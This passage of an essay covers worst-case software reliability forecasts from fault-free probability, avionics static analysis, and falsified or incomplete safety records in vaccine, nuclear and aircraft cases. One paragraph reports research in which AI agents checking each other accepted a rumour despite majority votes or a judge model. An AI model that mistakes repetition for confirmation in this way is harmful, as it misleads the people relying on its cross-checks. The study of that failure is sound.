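British nuclear inspectors want good development records as well as independent checks, but they have no formula for how much confidence the records add. The reliability theorists Bev Littlewood, John Rushby, Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo have worked out such a formula for software. It combines *p*, the probability that the software has no faults, with its history of use without failure.

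Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that *p* has an advantage over a failure rate when software is reused. A failure rate depends on how often each kind of input arises, which may change when the program moves to another plant or airline. A fault-free program stays fault-free after the move if the range of inputs and the correct responses are the same. Strigini and Povyakalo think developers can sometimes achieve fault-freeness in inherently simple products.

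### Deriving the forecast

Call each occasion on which the software has to act a *demand*. It might be a flight, or an emergency that should shut down a reactor. Fault-free software survives any number of demands. If faulty software fails on each demand with probability *q*, independently of the others, it survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Weighting the two cases by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the formula that certifiers could apply to aircraft:

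*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Now suppose the software has already handled *k* demands without failing. The chance that it will handle *m* more is the chance of surviving all *k* + *m*, divided by the chance of surviving the first *k*:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ᵏ].

Nobody knows *q*, so a cautious assessor picks the value that makes this forecast as bad as possible. That value lies between the extremes. If *q* were very high, say one failure in ten demands, the software would almost certainly have failed already, so a clean run would be strong evidence that there is no fault. A fault with a tiny *q* would probably stay hidden during the next *m* demands too.

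To find it, let *x* = (1 − *q*)ᵏ, the chance that faulty software would have survived the first *k* demands, and let *r* = *m*/*k*. The forecast becomes

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*^(1+*r*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*].

Setting the forecast's derivative to zero gives (1 + *r*)*px*^*r* + *r*(1 − *p*)*x*^(1+*r*) = *p*. At that point the forecast equals the derivative of its numerator divided by the derivative of its denominator, which is (1 + *r*)*x*^*r*. If the forecast covers a period as long as the software has already run, *r* is 1 and the equation is a quadratic with the solution *x* = √*p*/(1 + √*p*). The worst-case forecast is then 2√*p*/(1 + √*p*), which is 97.4% for *p* = 0.9.

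The same method gives the other forecasts for *p* = 0.9 after 1,000 demands without a failure:

| Further demands | Worst value of *q* | Chance of no failure is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,400 | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 4,000 | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 21,000 | 90.5% |

The forecast never falls below 90%, because the software has at least a 90% chance of containing no fault. As the assessor looks further ahead, the 1,000 demands affect the forecast less, and it depends almost entirely on *p*.

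A real assessor would be unsure about *q* and might assign some probability to each of many values. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this uncertainty cannot give a worse result than the single worst value of *q*. Roughly, if faulty programs vary in how often they fail, those that survive the first *k* demands tend to be the ones that fail less often, so they are more likely to survive the next *m*.

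Treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely avoids the calculation, but it makes a clean run look like much stronger evidence than it is. The assumption looks pessimistic because it implies that faulty software fails, on average, on half of all demands. But such software would rarely survive even a few demands, so a clean run all but rules it out. With *p* = 0.9 and 1,000 clean demands, the assumption puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about one in 18,000. In the worst case, the chance could be one in 38.

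The table also shows that the worst *q* depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. The assessor therefore can't use the revised beliefs behind one row as a cautious starting point for another forecast, but has to start each forecast from the original *p* and include all the failure-free use to date.

### Growing a fleet in stages

Suppose that an airliner's flight software has a probability *p* = 0.9 of being free of faults and has completed 1,000 test flights without a failure. The chance that it completes the next 10,000 safely is at least 92.7%. If it does, the chance for the 10,000 after that is at least 97.5%. Rushby and colleagues use this reasoning to justify letting a new aircraft type into service in stages.

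*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a fleet of self-driving vehicles can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, a quantity known as the *confidence horizon*. The result depends on *p*, the assessor's prior probability that the vehicles have no fault that could cause an accident. To be 95% confident that the fleet will complete as much operation again without an accident, the assessor needs a *p* of 0.82. Five times as much requires 0.92, and 100 times as much requires 0.95, at which point past operation adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence. At the same confidence level, a *p* of 0.5 is enough for a further fifth of the operation to date.

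With *p* = 0.92 and a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident justify another ten months of operation. A growing fleet has a shorter horizon because it covers the same distance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. The fleet therefore takes √6, or about 2.45, years from the start to cover six times its first-year distance, so the horizon after one year is about 17 months instead of five years.

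A sudden expansion can shrink the horizon sharply. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops from ten years to about ten months as production starts. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A regulator could set a minimum horizon and let the company expand only as fast as that allows.

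Slow growth does not change the chance that the software contains a fault. At *p* = 0.92, there is still up to an 8% chance that a fault will eventually cause an accident in the fleet. But with slower growth, an accident after a given distance would happen with fewer vehicles on the road, and the company would have had longer to notice trouble.

Bishop and colleagues think a substantial *p* is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a crane that moves itself around a factory, but they do not expect it for a car that relies on machine learning and drives on public roads. An assessor of such a car might have some confidence that its accident rate is below a very small limit, which for a short period is almost as good as having no fault. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence for each stage. One car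 could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars could continue for just over four months. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, treating the low accident rate as equivalent to having no fault is a reasonable approximation for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

The approximation does not hold indefinitely. If the assessor starts with a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, the worst-case forecast can never be based on a lower rate, even after a billion demands without a failure. Only further evidence about the car, such as more simulation or analysis, could justify a lower limit.

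These calculations also assume that the software and its use stay the same. Data from summer driving is weak evidence about winter driving, and a single test car cannot cover every region where the fleet will operate. Self-driving cars get frequent software updates, so the past record applies to a new version only if someone can show that the update did not make the car less safe.

### What one failure does

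If a fault in the software causes a failure, the probability *p* that the software is fault-free drops to zero, however long it had run without failing. The assessor then has no justified belief about how often the fault will cause failures, so the cautious forecast is that another may come soon.

Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that some readers will find this fragile, but they see it as an advantage because it matches what engineers do. When a product fails despite a reputation for having almost no design faults, engineers usually take it out of service and look for the cause. They may repair the fault, which creates a new product that needs its own *p*. Or they may show that something other than the design caused the failure, or that the fault is rare enough to tolerate.

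Whether it is reasonable to lose all confidence after a failure depends on when the failure happens. If a car is required to have no more than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, either the car is worse than required or something happened that had at most about a one in 1,000 chance. But a car that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres and about a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Bishop and his co-authors accept that their method is inadequate once a car has driven so far that a few accidents no longer show it is unacceptable.

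Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since solved a more general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states a confidence for each. Their theorem gives the lowest possible chance of surviving the next *m* demands after any number of successes and failures. An assessor who gave some weight to small but non-zero failure probabilities can therefore still make a forecast after a failure. The forecast falls with each failure and rises with each success.

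The theorem still assumes that demands are independent, but failures can cluster, for example when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the results. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if an assessor allows for dependence between tests and starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence that the software is reliable enough. This is because the assessor may start to suspect that the successes are correlated and so are weaker evidence than they seem. They also found that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

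The forecasts depend on good records of use as well as of development. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but a less detailed log might show four failures without distinguishing between the kinds. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. They also describe recent methods for carrying experience over from an earlier version of a system, which help when the new version has little of its own.

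### Where *p* comes from

All these forecasts depend on a value of *p* that somebody has to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo outline two ways to do it.

One way to estimate *p*, the probability that a product has no dangerous fault, is to look at the organisation's earlier products. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects, ten successes out of ten give the next project only an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, which is too low for flight software. But if success means having no dangerous fault, 11/12 is a *p* of about 0.92, which is high enough to predict, with 95% confidence, safe operation for five times as much use as a fleet has already had. Reaching a *p* of 0.99 would take 98 products in a row without a dangerous fault.

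Nobody can know that the ten earlier products were fault-free. At most, we know that people examined them closely and used them for a long time without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing certainty that each product was fault-free with confidence that its failure probability is close to zero, and then using the worst case as before.

The other way is to estimate how many faults programmers make and how many the checks catch. Suppose programs of a certain kind have an average of two dangerous faults before checking, and the checks find 95% of them, leaving an average of 0.1. If the faults arise independently, the chance that none remain is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the programs start with an average of ten faults, the same checks give a chance of only 61%. A record of thorough checking therefore supports a high *p* only if there were few faults to begin with, which is more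 likely in small, simple programs. Again, the estimates come from programs in which some faults may have gone uncounted.

Strigini and Povyakalo's discussion of expert judgement gives a reason to doubt the estimates that Rushby and colleagues would ask certifiers to make. People who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. A software certifier works on comparatively few products and may never learn how reliable the best ones were.

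Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of "probability of perfection". It can be a fact about a population, such as the proportion of programs made by a given method that are fault-free, or an assessor's confidence that a particular program is fault-free. Data on a development process are evidence about the first, but the regulator needs the second, and two programs made by the same method can deserve different levels of confidence. Some of Zhao's cautious calculations gave very low results, which he suggests could still serve as a warning when someone claims more on the basis of looser reasoning.

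Small doubts strongly affect these calculations. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails once in ten million missions, but thinks that otherwise it might fail once in 100. The overall chance of failure on the next mission is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt. Halving the doubt would halve the risk, but improving the claimed rate to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

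When licensing the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, regulators made a judgement of this kind that was later tested. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the main protection software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted that figure based on the production process and extensive static analysis, and statistical testing after licensing supported it with high confidence. However, this was a modest claim about one program, and the test results do not show whether the original claim was true.

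### Static analysis of certified avionics code

If a stricter process makes dangerous faults less likely, code certified to a higher level should contain fewer of them. Britain's Ministry of Defence had analysts examine the avionics software of several military aircraft, often after the developer had finished it. Andy German, who led a group of safety engineers at the British company QinetiQ, described the results in CrossTalk (2003), an American defence software journal. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems including engines, fuel, anti-icing and brakes. German cites an earlier report on the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft, but his figures cover a range of systems and he does not separate them by aircraft.

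German reports that the analysts found no significant difference in the frequency of anomalies between code developed to Level A and Level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard, although only Level A required tests that met the strictest coverage criterion. The anomalies included harmless oddities as well as real errors. The analysts also found "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels. If German means code that can never run, coverage measurements should have exposed it, because both levels required the tests to run every statement.

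The programming language seemed to matter much more:

| Language | Average lines of code per anomaly |
|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 |
| Ada | 40 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis | 250 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At that rate, a 100,000-line program in SPARK would contain about 400 anomalies, four of them relevant to safety. If such anomalies were scattered at random, the chance of having none would be about 2%. For a 3,000-line program, the expected number of safety-relevant anomalies is 0.12, and the chance of having none is about 89%. This is a very rough guide to *p*, because the 1% figure covers all the languages together, an anomaly with safety implications may never cause a catastrophe, and the code had not yet been corrected for what the analysts found. Still, it supports the view that a high *p* is much more plausible for a small program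 than for a large one.

German's comparison of the two levels is evidence against the idea that Level A code is a hundred times safer than Level B code, as the failure rates attached to the levels might suggest. It is weaker evidence about the standard as a whole, because Levels A and B share almost all their objectives, and the shared work could be preventing most anomalies at both levels. Testing this would require a comparison with code from lower levels or code written without the standard. German also doesn't report how many programs he compared at each level, how their languages and complexity differed, or whether the anomalies at one level were more serious. Level A functions may be harder to program, in which case similar anomaly rates could conceal a benefit from the extra Level A work.

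For the same reasons, the comparison cannot settle Jackson's doubt about whether the strictest coverage criterion is worth its cost. Testing and static analysis may also find different faults. German concludes that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis will find, and he recommends doing both. Developers could have used the extra coverage tests to find and remove some dangerous faults, but too few to change the overall anomaly rate. A better study would give testers the same faulty programs and the same number of tests, require only some of the testers to meet the criterion, and count the dangerous faults each group found.

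Strigini and Povyakalo admit that their approach needs general evidence about how well development methods work, which is not widely available. They expect the approach to be most useful at first to organisations that collect good data on their own products. A car maker, for instance, could use it to decide whether the risk of a mass recall is acceptable.

### The service record of airliner software

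The Airbus A320 series relies on software for flight control, and by 2014 it had made over 62 million flights, according to Rushby and colleagues. Suppose flight-control software never caused a crash on those flights by departing from its requirements. By the rule of three, the rate of such crashes would be below about one in 20 million flights, with 95% confidence, or about one in 40 million hours at two hours a flight. That upper bound is still about 24 times the target of one in a billion hours.

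The record looks more useful in the theory of fault-freeness, which requires only enough past flights for the period ahead. If the software started with a probability *p* of 0.9 of having no fault and had flown 62 million times without failing, it would have at least a 97.4% chance of surviving another 62 million flights. The flights cannot show that it has no fault, though, because software that failed on average once in a billion flights would have had a 94% chance of the same record.

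A count of flights also combines flights that tested different programs, because the series includes several models and engineers have revised the software over the years. The count leaves out any software failure that pilots corrected or a backup system contained if nobody traced it to the software.

The record also cannot show how much of the safety is due to the certification standard, because there is no comparable fleet of airliners with uncertified flight-control software. If Downer is right, the safety comes mostly from designs that change slowly and from lessons learned from earlier accidents. Supporters of the standard can reply that if the process produced many dangerous faults, this would probably be apparent by now. That is a reasonable inference about the combination of the standard, the experienced companies that apply it and the aircraft they build. It offers much less support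 for a new company that follows the same standard on an unfamiliar kind of aircraft.

### When the requirements are unsafe

The A320's record looks different if it includes cases where the software met its requirements. In the Warsaw accident of 1993, the software disabled reverse thrust as specified, so a count of programs that departed from their requirements would leave that accident out.

Strigini and Povyakalo treat any software behaviour that violates safety in use as the result of a fault, even if the written requirements called for it. They note that a subcontractor might reasonably use a narrower definition, under which software is fault-free if it meets the specification in the contract. The two definitions give different values of *p*. Software is fault-free in the wider sense only if its requirements are safe and it meets them. If an assessor is 95% confident that the requirements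 are safe, and 99% confident that the software meets them if they are, *p* is about 94%. Better coding and testing could raise *p* to 95% at most.

Records made under DO-178C are mostly evidence that the software meets its requirements, not that the requirements were correct, and German notes that static analysis cannot show that they were correct either. Yet coding errors rarely caused the fatal accidents in the analysis that Jackson cited.

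Unsafe requirements can also defeat a backup. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems in which a complicated main channel is backed up by a second channel so simple that it may be perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the second is imperfect. Even if an imperfect second channel always fails when the main one does, both fail on only one demand in a million. But if engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, they may have built the same mistake into both channels. The example adds a one in 100,000 chance of failure from common causes like this, based on a limit used in the British nuclear industry. This brings the total to 1.1 in 100,000, about nine-tenths of which comes from common causes.

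*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) mentions the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly a thorough and costly safety assessment can go wrong. In both crashes, the flight-control software followed its design when it pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Perfect coding and testing against that design would not have prevented either crash. Test flights could have exposed the danger only if the sensor had failed during one of them, or if the engineers had simulated that failure and its effect on the crew.

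## Whether the records are true and complete

Any forecast from development records and service logs assumes that they are accurate. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a product contains a hazard, and the maker's record is clean. If the hazard were absent, the record would certainly be clean. If it were present, the record would still be clean 20% of the time. The probability that the hazard is present is then

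0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%.

The 20% can include both hazards that staff missed and hazards that they found but left out of the record. If each accounts for half, recording every finding would reduce the probability of a hazard after a clean record from about 2.2% to 1.1%. A better instrument would not remove the half of the risk that comes from unrecorded findings.

### Records that could all be wrong together

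More records from the same maker help only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. The table continues the example, with the same 20% chance that any one record is misleading.

| Clean records | Errors are independent | A quarter of the errors affect every record | All records are wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 0.81% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
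| 5 | 0.004% | 0.55% | 2.2% |

In the third column, there is a 5% chance that something would make every record clean even with the hazard present, such as a manager telling all the staff to leave the hazard out. The probability that the hazard is present then never falls below 0.55%, however many clean records the maker supplies.

A long run of agreement can even be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses who each pick the same suspect from a police line-up. An ordinary witness recognises a guilty suspect only about half the time, but in a badly run line-up 90% of witnesses might pick the suspect, guilty or not. As more witnesses agree, a bad line-up becomes the more likely explanation. If one line-up in 100 is bad and the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability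 of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The same applies to a factory's paperwork. Suppose honest inspectors note some minor defect in 10% of jobs. They would then produce fifty reports in a row with no defect only about 0.5% of the time. An auditor who initially saw a 1% chance that staff were copying out clean reports should now put that chance at about 66%.

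AI systems that check each other's work have a similar problem. In experiments reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents that had read the same material accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or when another model with access to the original material acted as judge. The paper suggests that such systems should record which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added, so that a later agent doesn't mistake repetition for confirmation.

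### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. The claim was that no live virus remained. The US government licensed six manufacturers on 12 April 1955, the day the results of a large field trial came out, and began releasing vaccine within a day.

For each lot, the maker submitted a *protocol*, a detailed record of how it had made and tested the vaccine. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), officials released most lots after reviewing these protocols. Before release, they had finished their own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half of the lots, and tests in monkeys on six.

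By 26 April, officials had reports of six children who had caught polio after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Cutter recalled its vaccine the next day. Of 55 paralysed children with complete records, 43 had first lost movement in the injected limb. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives the final toll as 164 people paralysed and ten dead.

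Manufacturers did not have to report lots that failed, so the protocols covered only the lots they wanted to release. At a meeting on 5 and 6 May, government advisers received data on the manufacturers' whole production, including the failures. The Public Health Service concluded that live virus had "not infrequently" survived after the treatment should have killed it all. The companies could have filled in every protocol truthfully without anyone in government learning this.

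The failed lots mattered because they were evidence about the lots that passed. In *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore (1956) imagined a manufacturer whose lots all contain one live virus particle per litre. If the laboratory tests 4.5 litres of each lot and detects every particle in the sample, about one lot in 90 will pass by luck (e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011). That lot is as contaminated as the 89 that failed. Someone who sees only its protocol has no reason to worry, but anyone who sees all 90 results would reject it.

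They turned this into a rule. If lots contain *m* particles per cubic centimetre and the laboratory tests *v* cubic centimetres from each lot, the proportion that pass is *Y* = e^(−*mv*). The chance that a single dose of one cubic centimetre contains live virus is *P* = 1 − e^(−*m*), which equals 1 − *Y*^(1/*v*). The pass rate can therefore be used to estimate contamination in released lots. With 4,500 cubic centimetres tested, keeping *P* below five in 100,000 requires a pass rate of at least 80%. A manufacturer with a true pass rate of 80% would get 20 passes in a row only about 1% of the time, so 20 in a row would be good evidence that the rate was higher. If contamination varies from lot to lot, *P* for the released lots is no higher than the formula gives.

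The statisticians also found that a true and complete record of the treatment would not have been enough to show that a batch was safe. Salk had extrapolated from the first two or three days of treatment, much as drug makers do for spores killed by steam, and this implied that six days' treatment would leave one infectious dose in 125 million cubic centimetres. But if tissue debris shielded one particle in a million, the early measurements would look the same and the vaccine would end up with one infectious dose in every 50 cubic centimetres. The statisticians compared one manufacturer's treatment curves for 12 batches that later tested positive with those for 17 that tested negative, and could not tell the two groups apart.

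Officials revised the requirements in late May 1955. Manufacturers had to test larger and more uniform samples at two critical points in production, and Public Health Service scientists began working inside the plants. A new committee had to approve each lot. It gave the plant's record of consistent results as much weight as the lot's own tests, although Cornfield and colleagues noted that the committee had no precise definition of consistency.

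The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Standards for Viral Vaccines* (1996) later made the requirement exact. A manufacturer could release a lot only if it belonged to a run of five consecutive lots, made by the same process, that had all tested negative for live poliovirus. The same applied to the batches of each virus type that went into the lot. Five is fairly lenient, since a manufacturer with a pass rate of 80% would get five in a row about a third of the time. But the rule made a failed lot count against the lots made before and after it, so a company could no longer simply discard it and carry on.

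By the end of 1955, manufacturers had released another 37.5 million cubic centimetres of vaccine with no known cases linked to it. They had improved the process and the tests together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But better tests would probably have caught the Cutter contamination. When laboratories later examined 16 of the 17 Cutter lots, all six that had caused excess polio tested positive.

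### The Davis-Besse reactor lid, 2002

In the Cutter case, the government had not asked for the results it needed. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the regulator did ask, but received misleading answers.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. The absence claim was that no leak had seriously damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded such damage was unlikely because staff would find a leaking nozzle first, and that the NRC agreed. Confidence in the lid therefore depended on records of leak inspections.

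In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators how they had inspected theirs. Its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, overstated in its written replies how thorough its past inspections had been, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Deposits of boric acid had covered part of the lid, so inspectors could not see the metal underneath. A work order from 2000 recorded that staff had cleaned the lid without deviation, although they had left some of the deposits in place.

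In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity through the full thickness of the steel, more than 15 centimetres. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back the pressurised water. Nobody was hurt. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees, neither of whom went to prison.

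False statements only partly explain the damage. The NRC's own task force thought it was preventable, and *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* lists the task force's three reasons why it happened. The NRC, the owner and the industry had not followed up what other plants had experienced. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention. The NRC had not put together information it already had or could have obtained. Honest answers in 2001 would probably have led to an earlier shutdown, but much of the corrosion had happened by then.

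The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In February 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect the bare metal of the lid and test the nozzles at set intervals, so a plant could no longer rely on the argument that somebody would have noticed a leak.

### The Le Creusot forge files, 2016

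At Davis-Besse, the NRC could settle the question by having someone look at the lid. A forging that has been inside a working reactor for decades is much harder to check.

The forge at Le Creusot in Burgundy, owned by the French nuclear company Areva, made large steel parts for reactors. Buyers and regulators relied on each part's manufacturing file as evidence that the part had no flaws or weak areas that might let it crack. The file contained the part's chemical analyses, heat treatment and test results.

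In 2015 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, announced that Areva had tested parts of the vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville and found too much carbon in the steel, which makes it less resistant to cracking. ASN asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's work, and later to extend the review to earlier years. In May 2016 ASN announced that Areva had found irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965, roughly 50 of them in French reactors then in service. The irregularities included inconsistencies, alterations and omissions in production details and test results.

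One part was a section of a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant. The forge had cut too little off the original ingot, which risked leaving steel of the wrong composition in the finished part, and the file that ASN received did not mention this. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016 and restored it in March 2018, after the operator, EDF, had justified the part with further tests and calculations. This work kept the reactor shut for nearly two years. Most of the other irregularities had no effect on safety. A false file leaves the owner without evidence that the part is safe, but it does not prove that the part is dangerous.

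In 2017 ASN required EDF to review the forge's files for each reactor before restarting it after refuelling, and to finish the reviews by the end of 2018. ASN also adopted a plan against fraud, with more checks by outside laboratories and a website where people could report suspicions in confidence.

### The Boeing 737-9 door plug, 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (June 2025), found that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing before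 Boeing delivered the aircraft.

When an airline accepts a new aircraft, it relies on the claim that the factory has left nothing unfinished. Boeing's main evidence for that claim was its record of completed jobs and inspections. Workers had taken out the bolts and opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets next to it. Boeing's procedure required a *removal record* whenever someone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record lists the work needed to put the part back and the inspections that must follow.

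Nobody created a record that the door plug had been opened. Someone later closed it without the bolts, and no inspector checked it because there was no record to trigger an inspection. A photograph from Boeing shows the plug closed with the bolts missing. The photograph was better evidence than anything in the official file, but nobody was using photographs to check for missing bolts.

The NTSB did not attribute the omission to deceit. Workers rarely opened door plugs, and no one on duty when this one was opened and closed had done the job before. The procedure for removals was long and hard to use, and training in it was poor. Staff had had trouble complying with it for at least ten years, despite several corrections that Boeing made and the FAA accepted. The FAA's record systems could not identify recurring problems. Boeing's separate process for postponing work might have given someone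 another chance to notice the missing bolts, but staff had not applied it correctly either.

The airline could not easily have found the fault either, because the plug had crept upwards by only fractions of an inch on earlier flights, too little to see in a routine pre-flight check.

The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. They include a redesigned plug for new aircraft, changes to aircraft already flying, and better training and tracking for removals, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. A design that makes an unsecured plug obvious, or impossible to close, would protect passengers even if a worker forgot the paperwork again.

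### Which remedies suit which failure

These cases involve different problems. *Falsification*, as at Le Creusot and Davis-Besse, means recording something known to be untrue. *Selective reporting*, as with the discarded vaccine lots, means giving the regulator accurate records that leave out unfavourable results. In the Boeing factory, work went unrecorded. With heparin, plants later in the supply chain could have kept honest records about material that someone had adulterated before it arrived.

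**Recording work as it happens.** A worker who fills in a sheet at the end of the week may forget a step or assume that it went normally. Recording each step at the time reduces such mistakes and makes a false entry harder to make up, because it has to match clocks, instruments and other people's entries. But Boeing already required a record before anyone opened the plug, and such a rule does little when staff do not realise that it covers their work. Physical controls are more reliable for such work. If the factory issues bolts in a counted tray that has to come back empty, four left-over bolts will show that a job is unfinished even if nobody recorded it. Makers of sterile drugs similarly count the units going into and out of the steriliser.

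To prevent selective reporting, a regulator needs a list of every lot or test the maker started, each numbered before anyone knows its result. The maker must then explain any gap in the numbers. Without such a list, a company whose lots fail half the time can submit only the successes and appear to have a perfect record. The rule of five consecutive vaccine lots has the same weakness if a company can relabel a failure as an experiment or attribute it to a different process. Regulators also have to avoid punishing honest reporting. A plant that tests more thoroughly for live virus will report more failures than a careless one, and may seem worse until someone compares how much each plant tested.

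An **audit trail** is an automatic log of who entered or changed each item and when. American drug rules have required one for many electronic records since 1997. It can expose a result that someone altered after a failed test, which would have been useful at a forge that kept paper files. It cannot show that the original entry was true, or that someone removed a bolt without recording it. It also offers little protection if the people who want to change the data control the computer, so someone outside the company should receive a copy of each entry as it is made.

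If 2% of a company's files are false, an auditor who examines 150 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one. But the auditor also has to recognise it as false. If auditors recognise only one false file in five, they need to examine about 750 files for a 95% chance of catching one. Comparing each file with the instrument's raw data, or testing the part again, makes false files easier to recognise, so the auditor needs far fewer files.

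Sampling files can't detect unrecorded work, because that work has no file. The auditor has to start from the product. Inspecting 300 randomly chosen fittings on finished aircraft would give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of all such fittings, whether or not anyone had recorded the work. The inspection would still probably miss a rare mistake on a single aircraft.

Unannounced inspections give a company less time to tidy up or write missing records, and let inspectors watch people work. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories that supply the United States, where it had usually given notice. But inspectors can see only what is happening on the day they visit. The irregularities at Le Creusot went back decades, and surprise visits in 2016 could not have shown how workers forged a part in 1970. Permanent staff on site, like the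 scientists sent to the vaccine plants in 1955, see more, but they may come to depend on the company's goodwill.

Employees may know that a record is false even when it would deceive any auditor. Confidential reporting lets them tell the regulator, and American law forbids nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. But legal protection often comes late, after the employee has lost the job and must prove why. Reporting also works only if somebody knows that something is wrong. None of the workers on duty when Boeing's door plug was opened and closed said they knew who had opened it.

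**Penalties.** A company that gains $1 million from a false record and has a one in 20 chance of being caught will lose money on average only if the penalty exceeds $20 million. Raising the chance of detection to one in two lowers that figure to $2 million, so fines and inspection work best together. Prosecuting individuals may deter them more than a fine that shareholders pay. But penalties do not help people who misunderstand a procedure, and punishing honest mistakes as severely as lies gives staff a reason to hide their mistakes.

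In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the door-plug accident. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. A signature given under that pressure would have looked the same in the file as an honest one.

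## What may be kept from the public, the buyer and the regulator

An accurate record helps only the people who can read it. Companies in all three industries withhold some records from the public and their customers, usually on the understanding that a regulator has seen them or could ask to.

### Drug master files

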